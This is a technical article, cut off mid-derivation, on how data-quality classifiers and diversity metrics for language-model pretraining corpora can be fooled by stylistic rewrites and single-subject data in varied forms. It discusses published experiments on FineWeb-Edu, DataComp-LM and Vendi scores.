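# How data-quality scorers are gamed by single-domain data that looks diverse, and how to test a scorer against adversarial data

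## What data-quality scorers measure, and what they cannot see

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, most of which come from the web. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is poor training material, such as spam, product listings, menus, and the first two lines of paywalled articles. Nobody can read trillions of words, so developers filter them with quality scorers, which are automatic procedures that assign a number to text. Developers use that number as a proxy for the text's value as training data. A scorer produces a document score when it grades a single text and a corpus score when it grades a whole collection.

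In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) reduced a pool of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) to 200 billion by applying cleaning rules and removing duplicates, before selecting anything with a classifier. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), curators usually normalise the text and identify its language, then remove near-duplicates before filtering individual documents.

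### How a text gets its number

The simplest scorers are hand-written rules that take raw text, sometimes with its web address, and pass or fail it. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists typical criteria, including punctuation distribution, the ratio of symbols to words, sentence length and keyword lists. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the steps behind FineWeb, a public English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb's developers blocked adult sites by address, required a score of at least 0.65 from a program that recognises English, limited repetition, and adopted the rules of an older corpus, C4, except the requirement that every line end in a punctuation mark. Rules like these catch broken pages but let fluent nonsense through.

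A trained classifier works from examples instead. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. The developer picks a small, trusted reference set, such as Wikipedia or a collection of books, and converts every document into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 in the paper's set-up) that places similar texts close together. A simple statistical model then learns to tell the reference documents from ordinary crawled pages. It gives each new page a score between 0 and 1, roughly the estimated probability that the page came from the reference set. (Strictly, the ranking follows a ratio of likelihoods.) Selecting pages by such a score is called classifier-based quality filtering (CQF), and the pipelines of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all included it. CQF improves benchmark results, but "quality" overstates what the score measures. Nait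 Saada and colleagues conclude that it is close to similarity of style or subject.

LLM raters are large language models prompted to grade text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a widely used example, in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have cost far too much, so the developers trained a small classifier to imitate its grades and used that to filter the corpus, producing FineWeb-Edu. The classifier has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*). Each page's score is therefore a small model's estimate of the grade the large model would have given, and that grade is itself a proxy. Zhang and colleagues warn that heavy use of LLMs for scoring and filtering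 introduces biases specific to the grading model.

Developers must decide how to use these scores to filter pages. One way is to set a threshold, such as keeping every page that scores at least 3. The amount of text kept depends heavily on the threshold. *GneissWeb* reports that a threshold of 3 on the FineWeb-Edu scale keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a recent language model, still lists FineWeb-Edu among its training data and reports that the filter removes about 92% of the original data.

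The other way to select documents is to fix the amount kept and let the cut-off score vary. Nait Saada and colleagues keep the top-scoring fraction of the pool, and Wettig and colleagues take the highest-ranking documents until they have filled a token budget. The choice matters because documents compete for places under a top fraction. Suppose a developer keeps the best tenth of 100,000 pages, and a supplier (anyone who contributes data to the pool) adds 1,000 texts that all score above the old cut-off. The developer now keeps 10,100 documents, including the supplier's 1,000, so 900 of the pages that were previously kept are displaced. Under a fixed threshold, those 900 would have stayed and the corpus would have grown by 1,000 documents.

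### Why a good average can hide a narrow corpus

Rules, classifiers and LLM raters all score one text at a time. The obvious way to score a whole dataset is to average those scores. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines dataset quality this way.

A corpus of three documents that score 4.6, 3.1 and 2.2 has an average score of 3.3. Replacing the two weaker documents with copies of the best one raises the average to 4.6, the highest that any corpus drawn from these documents can reach. The average rises even though the corpus now contains only one distinct document instead of three.

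An average of document scores depends only on those scores, so it doesn't measure breadth, meaning how many different subjects the documents cover. A thousand rewrites of one good document can average as high as a thousand good documents on different subjects, as long as the rewrites all score well. Deduplication would catch literal copies but is less effective against rewrites. A threshold also ignores breadth, because each document passes or fails independently of the others. So does selecting a top fraction, which compares documents only by score. Curators know this and usually handle breadth separately. For example, *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists mixing data from diverse domains as a separate step from filtering.

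Corpus-level diversity measures are supposed to fill this gap. They take the whole collection as input and usually output a single number. Havrilla and colleagues note that diversity, unlike quality, is hard to define for a single sample, so the common measures compare texts. OpenDataArena's *Heuristic Scorers*, the documentation for a set of data-scoring tools, describes several. One computes the share of words or short phrases that each pair of texts has in common and averages it over all pairs; low overlap counts as high diversity. Another does the same with the similarity of embeddings. A third sorts the embeddings into clusters and adds up how far the texts lie from their cluster centres. The Vendi score, which people interpret as the effective number of distinct items in a collection, also starts from pairwise similarities. All of these measure differences between texts, but those differences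 need not be differences of subject.

### Domain and form

A text's *domain* is its subject matter. Its *form* is everything that can change while the subject and the information stay the same, such as format, tone, vocabulary, length, layout and stated author.

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which labels web pages separately by topic and by format. It has 24 topics, such as Health, Religion, Travel, and Finance & Business, and 24 formats, such as News Article, Tutorial, User Review and Personal Blog. A large Llama model labelled sample pages under both schemes, and small classifiers trained on those labels then labelled the 200-billion-token corpus. (The paper uses "domain" for both topics and formats. Here it means subject matter only.) The two labels are nearly independent. On a scale where 0 means that a page's format gives no clue to its topic and 1 means that one determines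 the other, the whole corpus scores about 0.10. Some formats do favour a topic, as documentation tends to be about software, but mostly any subject can appear in any format, so the number of formats in a dataset does not show how many subjects it covers.

Document filters change the mix of topics and formats even when they aren't designed to. In Wettig and colleagues' data, selection with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the share of Knowledge Articles (the encyclopedia-like format) from 3.6% to 15.2%. It also raised Science & Technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and cut Finance & Business from 7.5% to 3.7%. The filter increased average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%, and sampling pages at random in the filtered data's proportions of topic and format recovered 84% of that gain. Much of the scorer's benefit therefore came from selecting certain kinds of page rather than finding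 the better pages within each kind.

One example of a varied-form single-domain corpus is a thousand texts on mortgage refinancing (paying off a home loan with a new loan on different terms), divided equally among encyclopedia entries, dialogues between a borrower and a broker, quizzes, news items and letters. Every text is fluent and correct, so the document scores may well be high. The corpus's phrase overlap will probably be lower than that of a thousand encyclopedia entries on the same subject, because a quiz and a letter use different stock phrases. Someone who looks only at those two numbers could mistake it for a good general corpus.

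WebOrganizer's labels would partly expose this single-domain collection. Personal finance belongs to Finance & Business, so nearly all of the thousand texts should get that one topic label out of 24, though a few might fall under Home & Hobbies, which includes real estate. The format labels would vary. Encyclopedia entries and news items have their own categories, but quizzes and letters don't, so a classifier that must assign one of 24 format labels would put them in the nearest category. The topic labels are coarse too. A thousand pages on taxes, insurance, marketing and human resources would also be labeled Finance & Business, although that collection would be much broader.

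Embeddings might do better than phrase counts here. When Wettig and colleagues grouped their corpus into 24 clusters by embedding, the clusters followed topic much more closely than format (0.46 against 0.13 on the same scale as before). But they used one embedding model on a corpus that covers all subjects. When every text has the same subject, embeddings can only reflect small differences within that subject and differences in form.

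### When a narrow corpus does harm, and who is responsible

Whether the mortgage corpus is flawed depends on the buyer. A lender that wants to train an assistant for refinancing customers may find it close to ideal, and its variety of form may even help, since customers write in different styles. The lender mostly needs the assistant to do well on the kind of task the corpus represents. Havrilla and colleagues read the literature as showing that data quality matters most for that, and that diversity matters most for performance on other kinds of task.

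The same thousand texts mislead when someone sells them, or scores them, as general data. The texts have not changed and neither have the scores, but now there is a claim about breadth attached, and the claim is false. A general developer who accepts it spends part of a fixed training budget on one corner of one subject. More finance is also not what such a developer is likely to be short of. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of topics that would best serve each of two common benchmarks, MMLU (broad knowledge) and HellaSwag (common sense). The share of Finance & Business fell in both cases, from 7.5% of the corpus to 3.3% and 6.8%. (A thousand texts would of course vanish in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The example is a scale model, or else a realistic size for a small specialised purchase.)

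A scorer can pass bad data even when nobody is trying to fool it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and a little over 7% of pages went from rejection to acceptance at a threshold of 3. A web author who happens to write in that style gets the same advantage. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* cites evidence that classifier filters can also make the opposite error and reject good text in dialect or colloquial language.

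Self-interested gaming starts when a supplier can gain from the score. A supplier paid by the number of texts a buyer accepts can earn the same amount with less work by writing up one subject in five forms instead of researching five subjects. The supplier can do this without intending to harm the buyer's model, or even thinking about it.

Malicious poisoning has a different goal, which is to make the trained model behave in a particular way. The attacker needs a high score only to get documents into the training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raise the possibility that malicious actors could exploit a classifier's bias toward a certain style to get their own content past the filter, though they did not test such an attack. Such an attacker cares whether particular documents are accepted and may not care how the corpus scores as a whole.

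A tester has to know whether to look for accidental or deliberate problems. Hand-checking a random sample of ordinary web pages should show roughly how often accidental ones occur. It is a poor guide to what a supplier will send after studying the scorer for a month, and the sample will most likely miss planted documents if there are only a few.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its link to the thing measured once somebody optimises it. Not all variants of the law need an adversary. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports a 2021 finding by Gao that aggressive filtering can make GPT-like models worse on a wide range of tasks, because the filter's proxy represents the real aim poorly. A developer can cause this by selecting very hard on the score, even if no supplier tries to game it.

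## How document classifiers come to reward style

When a developer keeps only the top few percent of pages by classifier score, those pages often don't look much like the trusted reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues trace this to what the classifier computes, and the same calculation shows how a change of style can raise a page's score.

### What the score ranks

Nait Saada and colleagues built filters from five reference sets, including OpenOrca, 3 million instruction-style texts produced with GPT models, and ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions with only about 2,250 documents. For each filter, they trained a logistic regression classifier on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from RedPajama-V2, a web crawl of 32 trillion tokens. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a document's embedding and converts it to a score between 0 and 1.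 They set the cut-off at the score exceeded by a chosen fraction k of documents in a sample of the crawl.

Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of drawing document x from the reference ("high-quality") set, and p_LQ(x) for the probability of drawing it from the ordinary crawl. Training mixes the two sources equally, so a document x from the mixture came from the reference set with probability

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

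An ideal classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x).

The score goes up whenever r(x) goes up, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio.

Suppose one page is very typical of both the reference set and the web, with p_HQ = 8 and p_LQ = 8 in arbitrary units. Its ratio p_HQ/p_LQ is 1 and its score is 0.5. A second page is four times rarer in the reference set (p_HQ = 2) but very rare on the web (p_LQ = 0.1), so its ratio is 20 and its score is about 0.95. The second page scores much higher even though it is less typical of the reference set.

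A text can therefore score well by resembling the reference set or by being unlike ordinary web text, and the ratio takes no account of which differences matter to a reader. If ordinary pages are full of first-person chat and the reference texts aren't, then first-person chat lowers the score, whatever information the page contains. (Real classifiers only approximate the ideal one. A logistic regression can use only what the embedding encodes, and it has to separate the two groups with a flat boundary.)

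### What happens as the filter tightens

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on corpora filtered at several values of k. Accuracy on ARC-Easy mostly rose as k shrank, except with a mathematics reference set, where it dipped at the smallest k, perhaps because the selected pages had become too specialised.

They also measured each model's loss on the reference set, meaning how badly the model predicts those texts. With every reference set except ARC-Easy, mild filtering lowered the loss and harsh filtering raised it again. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a collection of a million documents, the harshest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl did.

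For a model with unlimited capacity, that loss equals

H(D_HQ) + KL(D_HQ || D_CQF).

The first term is the entropy of the reference set, which doesn't depend on the filter. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the filtered data approximate the reference data. Only the second term can change with k, so a rising loss means the filtered corpus is moving away from the reference set. This evidence is indirect because the trained models were small, but the pattern held for four of the five reference sets.

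The loss curve is U-shaped because the filter also selects within the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues split KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As k shrank, loss on the top-scoring part kept falling while loss on the bottom part rose sharply, and averaging over the parts gives the U. A filter with cut-off τ on the ratio keeps crawled documents where r(x) ≥ τ, so the density of the filtered corpus is proportional to p_LQ(x) there and zero elsewhere. Since p_LQ(x) = p_HQ(x) / r(x), the filtered density is proportional to the reference density weighted by 1/r(x) above the cut-off and 0 below it. Reference texts that read like ordinary web pages therefore get no weight, even if their content is sound.

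This seems to help on benchmarks. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the whole set did not. In a separate comparison, importance sampling, which does try to imitate the reference distribution, predicted OpenOrca better than CQF but gave lower benchmark accuracy. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that CQF is useful mainly because it throws out bad pages. This also means that a page can score well mostly by lacking the usual marks of a bad one.

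Nait Saada and colleagues' evidence on where the selected pages lie in embedding space is weaker than their loss curves. They trained classifiers directly on benchmark questions, sorted the crawl into buckets by score, and compared each bucket's average embedding with that of the benchmark. The highest-scoring buckets were often not the closest, but other plots in the paper show selected data moving towards benchmarks as the filter tightens. All of these plots are two-dimensional projections of 384-dimensional vectors, which the researchers acknowledge are hard to do accurately.

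### Length, layout and vocabulary

Document length is one cue known for certain. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical RedPajama documents, and the classifier trained on OpenOrca scored shorter documents higher. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues matched the lengths of the ordinary web examples to those of the reference set. The KnowledgePile classifier never had the bias, so a developer can't assume that a bias found with one reference set will occur with another.

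Length is easy to check because it is a single number. Subtler cues are probably common, judging by how easily classifiers tell apart corpora that look alike to people. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to guess whether a text came from C4 or FineWeb, two datasets cleaned in similar ways. The model was right about 87% of the time. Two machine learning researchers, who took an hour and a half on average to label 100 texts, were right 63% of the time.

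Removing line breaks, bullet points and other layout cut the model's accuracy to 72%. A much cruder method that counts words and ignores their order still got 63%. Mansour and Heckel also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts under three prompts that allowed increasing freedom, and accuracy fell to 83%, 80% and 66%. Most of the drop came with the third prompt, which discouraged formatting. The classifier was evidently using layout, vocabulary and content together. CQF classifiers are simpler models and may not pick up the same cues, but they perform the same kind of task, and nothing in their training penalises them for relying on layout.

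Some developers have tried to guard against this. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a widely used open corpus, uses a fastText classifier, which works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The paper warns that certain material, if left in the reference documents, could make the classifier rely on "spurious" features instead of a page's main contents. Removing such material eliminates only the cues that someone has noticed.

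### Training a small model on an LLM's grades

The FineWeb-Edu classifier learns from Llama's grades instead of a reference set, but it can still reward style because the grading instructions mention style. Llama awards points one at a time. The third point requires a coherent text, which may resemble the introduction to a textbook. The fourth is for "a clear and consistent writing style", with exercises and solutions as an example of suitable content. The fifth requires writing that is easy to follow. These criteria are sensible for classroom use, but they allow a page to score higher without any new information.

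The instructions also restrict the subject matter. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the developers aimed the prompt at grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

The developers built the small model by training a linear regression on top of a frozen embedding model, using 410,000 of Llama's grades. They rounded its output to a whole number, so a raw score just above 2.5 passes the threshold of 3.

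The documentation page for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* compares the classifier's predicted grades on 46,867 held-out pages with those from Llama, whose grades it was trained on. The classifier gave 3,513 pages a 3 or more, and Llama had done the same for 2,679 (76%) of them. Llama had graded 4,339 pages at 3 or above in all, so the classifier missed 38% of the pages that Llama would have kept. Of the 834 pages the classifier wrongly accepted, 764 had a grade of 2 from Llama, just below the cutoff.

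The documentation reports this performance as an F1 score of 82% (F1 combines the two kinds of error into one figure). The F1 for accepted pages alone, calculated from the table, is about 68%. The 82% appears to be the average of that figure and the F1 for rejected pages, which are far more numerous and easier to classify correctly. The small model gave the top grade, 5, to only one of the 125 pages that Llama graded 5. Hugging Face also warns that for higher scores the model "might overfit to academic looking content".

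The FineWeb-Edu classifier has a 512-token limit, and its maintainers say they truncate longer documents to fit. Text past the limit therefore doesn't affect a document's score. The maintainers explained this on the classifier's public discussion board, in reply to divonysus's post *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*. NVIDIA sets the same default limit in its software for running this family of classifiers.

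A typical page loses only a modest amount of text, since FineWeb texts in Mansour and Heckel's test set averaged 621 tokens. But a 5,000-token report is scored on roughly its first tenth, and the rest has no effect on the result. A developer can avoid this by splitting the document into chunks, scoring each one and averaging the results, as *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) does. This takes more computation, but a good opening then counts only for its share of the text.

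### The Wikipedia-style experiment

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz designed their Wikipedia-style rewrites to test whether these scores depend on form. They drew the 100,000 original pages at random from FineWeb and told the rewriting model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, to keep every fact, add none, preserve names and dates exactly, and stay within 10% of the original length. Each page and its rewrite form a matched pair meant to differ only in style.

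They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. The last two come from the work behind *Nemotron-CC* (2024), another large corpus made from Common Crawl. All three classifiers use the same embedding model, so they are not fully independent.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly accepted at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
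| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier had the smallest average shift, but it did worst at a threshold of 4, where it still let in about 1% of the rewritten pages. A developer who compared only the averages would have called it the most robust of the three.

(In the abstract, including the version Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz published at the ACL conference in 2026, they give about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. In the body they assign 6% to that model and "over 7%" to NemoCurator Mixtral. The body is more specific, so 6% is the figure to use.)

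Six percent is large relative to the share of pages that pass in the first place. In Hugging Face's held-out sample, about 7.5% of pages reached the threshold. If Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's pages were similar, about 7,500 originals would have passed, and rewriting would have added around 6,000 more. They don't report how many pages moved from acceptance to rejection, so neither the net gain nor the full flip rate (the share of decisions that change in either direction) is known.

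One of their worked examples is a customer's first-person review of a chocolate-and-rose tea, with advice on how long to steep it. The rewrite adds a heading and describes in the third person how "a user" prepared the tea. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would get it into FineWeb-Edu. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from -0.04 to 1.79, still too low to be included. A lesson plan on binary code fell from 4.17 to 4.15. Rewriting seems to have little effect on the score of a page that already looks like teaching material.

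To see whether the effect depends on subject, they sorted FineWeb pages into 26 domains with an NVIDIA classifier, took 20,000 pages from each, and scored the originals and their rewrites with the FineWeb-Edu model. The rewrites scored higher in all 26 domains. In Books and Literature, the 25th percentile of the rewrites' scores was almost as high as the median of the originals' scores. The original pages' scores also varied considerably by domain, with Science among the highest.

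Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then asked whether the fault lies in the small classifier or in the LLM grades used to train it. Three master's students each graded 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of the LLM, Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that Llama grades generously, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the pages whose classifier scores had changed most between original and rewrite, where style mattered most.

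They also spread the sample evenly over Llama's grades, which alone could produce part of the gap. Most web pages earn low grades (Llama's average in Hugging Face's held-out sample was about 1.3), but an evenly spread sample averages around 2.5, and some of its 4s and 5s will be pages that Llama overrated by chance. A second set of graders no stricter than Llama would still give those pages lower grades. The 0.77 is therefore not a reliable estimate of Llama's average error on web text.

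The rewriting was also imperfect. The tea drinker wrote that they made the tea "yesterday", but this became "recently" in the rewrite, despite the instruction about dates. More importantly, there was no control group of pages rewritten in another style. An LLM's rewrite usually has tidy grammar and omits the original page's clutter, which might raise scores whether or not the style is encyclopedic.

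*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite medical web pages with more medical terms, without aiming for an educational style. The density of medical terms rose in all 15 medical subdomains, but educational scores rose in only some and stayed flat or fell slightly in the others. Rewriting with a language model therefore does not raise educational scores in every subdomain, which makes it more likely that the style of the rewrite matters.

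### Perhaps the rewritten pages really are better

Developers who deliberately rewrite web text can fairly object that if a rewritten page is better training material than the original, its higher score is correct.

*RePro* (2025) illustrates the disagreement. It presents a model trained to rewrite web pages for pretraining, and it measures success partly by the share of high-scoring rewrites that come from low-scoring originals. Simple prompting of a language model reached 31.0%, two earlier methods reached 42.5% and 39.0%, and RePro scored higher than all three. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz would count many of the same pages as failures of the filter. Only training a model on the text, not a classifier score, can settle which view is right.

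*From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German-first language model, tests whether rewriting improves low-scoring text. The model's developers took 84 billion tokens of German web text with low educational scores and had Qwen3-8B rewrite them as textbooks for experts, textbooks for children, or blog posts. Models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on text that originally scored higher, and clearly better than models trained on low-scoring text. This is good evidence that rewriting can add value.

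But those rewrites also changed the content. The rewriting model was instructed to compress the text, and its output came to only 73 billion tokens, probably because it left out repetitive, colloquial and uneducational passages. Removing padding gives a text more information per token. The rewrites in the Wikipedia-style experiment had to keep every fact and nearly the same length, so the German result doesn't directly apply to them.

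Rewriting does not always help, either. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared many ways of rewriting against DCLM, the filtered web corpus from *DataComp-LM*. DCLM averaged 13.77 across benchmarks, and two large synthetic datasets scored about the same. One approach reached 14.58, while prompts that extracted knowledge as lists scored between 0.6 and nearly 2 points below DCLM. Most methods added almost nothing beyond well-curated web text. DCLM is a demanding baseline, though, and a rewrite that fails to beat it may still improve on a poor original.

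The objection therefore limits what the Wikipedia-style experiment can prove. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no models, so they haven't shown that the newly admitted pages do harm, and some may well be improvements. They did show that the classifiers give different scores to texts with nearly the same information. The tea review is unlikely to have become over two points more *educational*, even if it became a slightly better text.

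When a supplier rewrites a low-scoring page before selling it, the buyer sees only the new version. The buyer therefore can't compare its score with the original's or test whether training on the rewrite helps more than training on the original, as a developer who rewrote the page could.

### Benchmark questions hidden in a web corpus

Another experiment shows how much the choice of training examples matters. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French-English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) investigated whether quality filters increase contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. They had estimated that 24% of the questions in the MMLU benchmark appear word for word in the training data of the open model OLMo 2, compared with 1% for its predecessor. The count is rough because some questions are generic enough to match by accident. The two models'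 developers had used different quality classifiers.

Godey and colleagues mixed 35 benchmark items into 99,965 FineWeb documents. Fifteen items came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science). Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers: the fastText model from *DataComp-LM*, an older fastText model that detects textbook-like writing, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and one of their own.

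The *DataComp-LM* classifier put all 25 MMLU and GSM8K items in its top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would raise their share from 25 in 100,000 documents to 25 in 5,000. That is an enrichment factor (share after selection divided by share before) of 20, the highest possible at this cut-off. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked benchmark items high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier gave them no particular advantage.

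Godey and colleagues attribute the differences between the classifiers to how each was trained. The *DataComp-LM* model was trained on synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so it gives high scores to a short question followed by a direct answer. FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt is about usefulness in school, which favours exam questions. For their own classifier, Godey and colleagues had Llama label pages as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. None of these criteria specifically favours questions with answers.

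This account is plausible but untested. The four classifiers differ in architecture and training data. The items differ from ordinary pages in subject as well as form, and the experiment had no matched pairs, such as the same questions written as ordinary paragraphs. Godey and colleagues don't report that all GPQA items reached the top 5% with the *DataComp-LM* classifier, although those items have the same question-and-solution layout, which suggests that layout alone doesn't explain the scores. With 35 items, a few unusual ones could also change the result.

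Godey and colleagues' own classifier still reads only the first 512 tokens of a page. Models trained on the data they selected scored lower on benchmarks than others of similar size, although an LLM judge tended to rate the models' writing higher. They list several other possible causes for the lower scores. They also observe that the classifiers that produce better benchmark results per training token are the ones that rank benchmark items highest. A developer who picks a filter by benchmark results may therefore be partly selecting for text that looks like benchmarks.

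### Which subjects score well

The FineWeb developers checked which subjects their classifier favours. They embedded 50,000 pages from the corpus before filtering and 50,000 after, and compared the sizes of the 100 densest topic clusters. Clusters about education and teaching, and about history, culture and politics, grew, while those about business, finance and law shrank, as did those about entertainment, travel and real estate. Models trained on the filtered data predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than models trained on unfiltered FineWeb, but predicted Reddit, Twitter and general web text worse.

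Wettig and colleagues found that the *DataComp-LM* classifier changes the mix of topics less than FineWeb-Edu does, but boosts a larger number of formats. The two classifiers also rank different websites highest. When *Nemotron-CC* applied both to one snapshot of Common Crawl, only 368 of the top 1,000 sites appeared on both lists. The paper treats this as a reason to combine the classifiers, since each finds good pages that the other misses. It also means that a high score from either one reflects the particular kinds of page that classifier selects for.

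The scores of a thousand texts on mortgage refinancing would depend heavily on the classifier. The FineWeb-Edu classifier would probably score most of them lower because of their subject, though an encyclopedic style could partly offset this. The DataComp-LM classifier might rate them more favorably, especially the quizzes and the dialogues in which a broker answers a borrower's questions.

When Wettig and colleagues repeated their random-sampling test with the *DataComp-LM* filter's mix of topics and formats, the random sample recovered only about a third of the filter's benchmark gain, compared with 84% for FineWeb-Edu. Most of the *DataComp-LM* filter's benefit must therefore come from choosing between pages of the same topic and format. Those choices could reflect sounder content or differences in style that the 24 format labels are too coarse to capture, and the sampling experiment doesn't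 show which.

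## How diversity measures mistake changes of form for breadth of subject

A developer could measure the diversity of the thousand mortgage texts in several ways. Some measures count words, others compare embeddings, and a few compare what a language model would learn from each text. Changes of form can affect all of them. But few experiments have varied form while holding the subject fixed, so much of the case against these measures comes from analyzing their formulas.

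### Counting words

The cheapest measure is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

An n-gram diversity score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the measure mainly captures form and often overlooks meaning.

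Distinct-1, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, can be higher for text on one subject than for text on three. The sentences "The main cause of scurvy is poor diet", "The main cause of rust is damp air" and "The main cause of inflation is excess demand" cover three subjects. They contain 24 words, 14 of them different, so their distinct-1 is 14/24, or 0.58. The sentences "Refinancing can lower your monthly payment", "Want smaller instalments? Swap the old loan" and "Borrowers who replace their mortgage may owe less each month" all make the same point about mortgages, but no word repeats, so their distinct-1 is 1, the maximum.

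Self-BLEU ranks the two sets the same way. BLEU comes from machine translation. It takes the shares of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word phrases that also occur in some reference texts, and combines them in a geometric mean, with a deduction for short texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the corpus as the reference:

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(text i, all the other texts).

A lower self-BLEU means more diversity. Each of the three "main cause" sentences shares 5 of its 8 words with the others, 3 of its 7 two-word phrases, 2 of its 6 three-word phrases and 1 of its 5 four-word phrases, which gives a self-BLEU of 0.37. The mortgage sentences share no words, so their self-BLEU is 0, the best possible value.

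Distinct-n also depends on the size of the corpus. Adding a second copy of a corpus doubles the total number of n-grams but adds almost no new ones, so the score roughly halves. The score also tends to fall as a corpus grows without copying, because common words recur more often. A small corpus on one subject can therefore score higher than a large one on many subjects, and scores are comparable only between samples of equal size.

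*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that paraphrasing keeps word counts up while content shrinks. The experiment started with 90 mathematics problems, each with two different correct solutions, and gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the steps of the other, until both followed the same approach in different words. Distinct-1 rose by 0.47%, even though one of the two approaches had disappeared. Distinct-2 fell by 6.3% and self-BLEU (inverted, so that higher means more diverse) fell by 17.9%, but distinct-2 fell in only 53 of the 90 problems and self-BLEU in 66. The Vendi score, computed from distances between solution steps, fell by just 4.2% overall, but it fell in 88 problems. The experiment varied the approach to a problem rather than the subject.

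### Comparing embeddings

Embedding models can place two differently worded sentences close together if they mean the same thing, which is why many developers prefer embeddings to word counts. The simplest embedding measure is the mean pairwise distance,

[2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j,

where eᵢ is the embedding of text i and cos is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). Anything that moves texts apart raises it, whether that is a new subject or a new tone.

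The Vendi score uses the same similarities differently. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, set out the definition. Fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair of texts, giving each text a similarity of 1 to itself. Compute the eigenvalues of K and divide them by their sum to get λ₁, …, λₙ. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

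The λs add up to 1, like shares, and the formula converts them into an effective number. If all the texts are identical, one λ is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no text resembles any other, every λ is 1/n and the score is n.

Suppose the mortgage corpus has 50 texts in each of 20 forms, and an encyclopedia corpus has 50 entries on each of 20 unrelated subjects, all in the same form. Suppose also that two texts get a similarity of w for sharing a domain, plus 1 − w for sharing a form. Texts within a group of 50 share both, so their similarity is 1. Let s be the similarity between texts in different groups. In the mortgage corpus, these texts share only their domain, so s = w. In the encyclopedia corpus, they share only their form, so s = 1 − w.

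The eigenvalues are easy to find. Multiplying K by a vector with the same value for every text scales that vector by 50(1 + 19s). A vector that is constant within each group, with group values that add up to zero, gets scaled by 50(1 − s), and there are nineteen independent vectors of this kind. All the other eigenvalues are 0. Dividing by the sum, which is 1,000, leaves

- one eigenvalue of (1 + 19s)/20, and
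- nineteen eigenvalues of (1 − s)/20.

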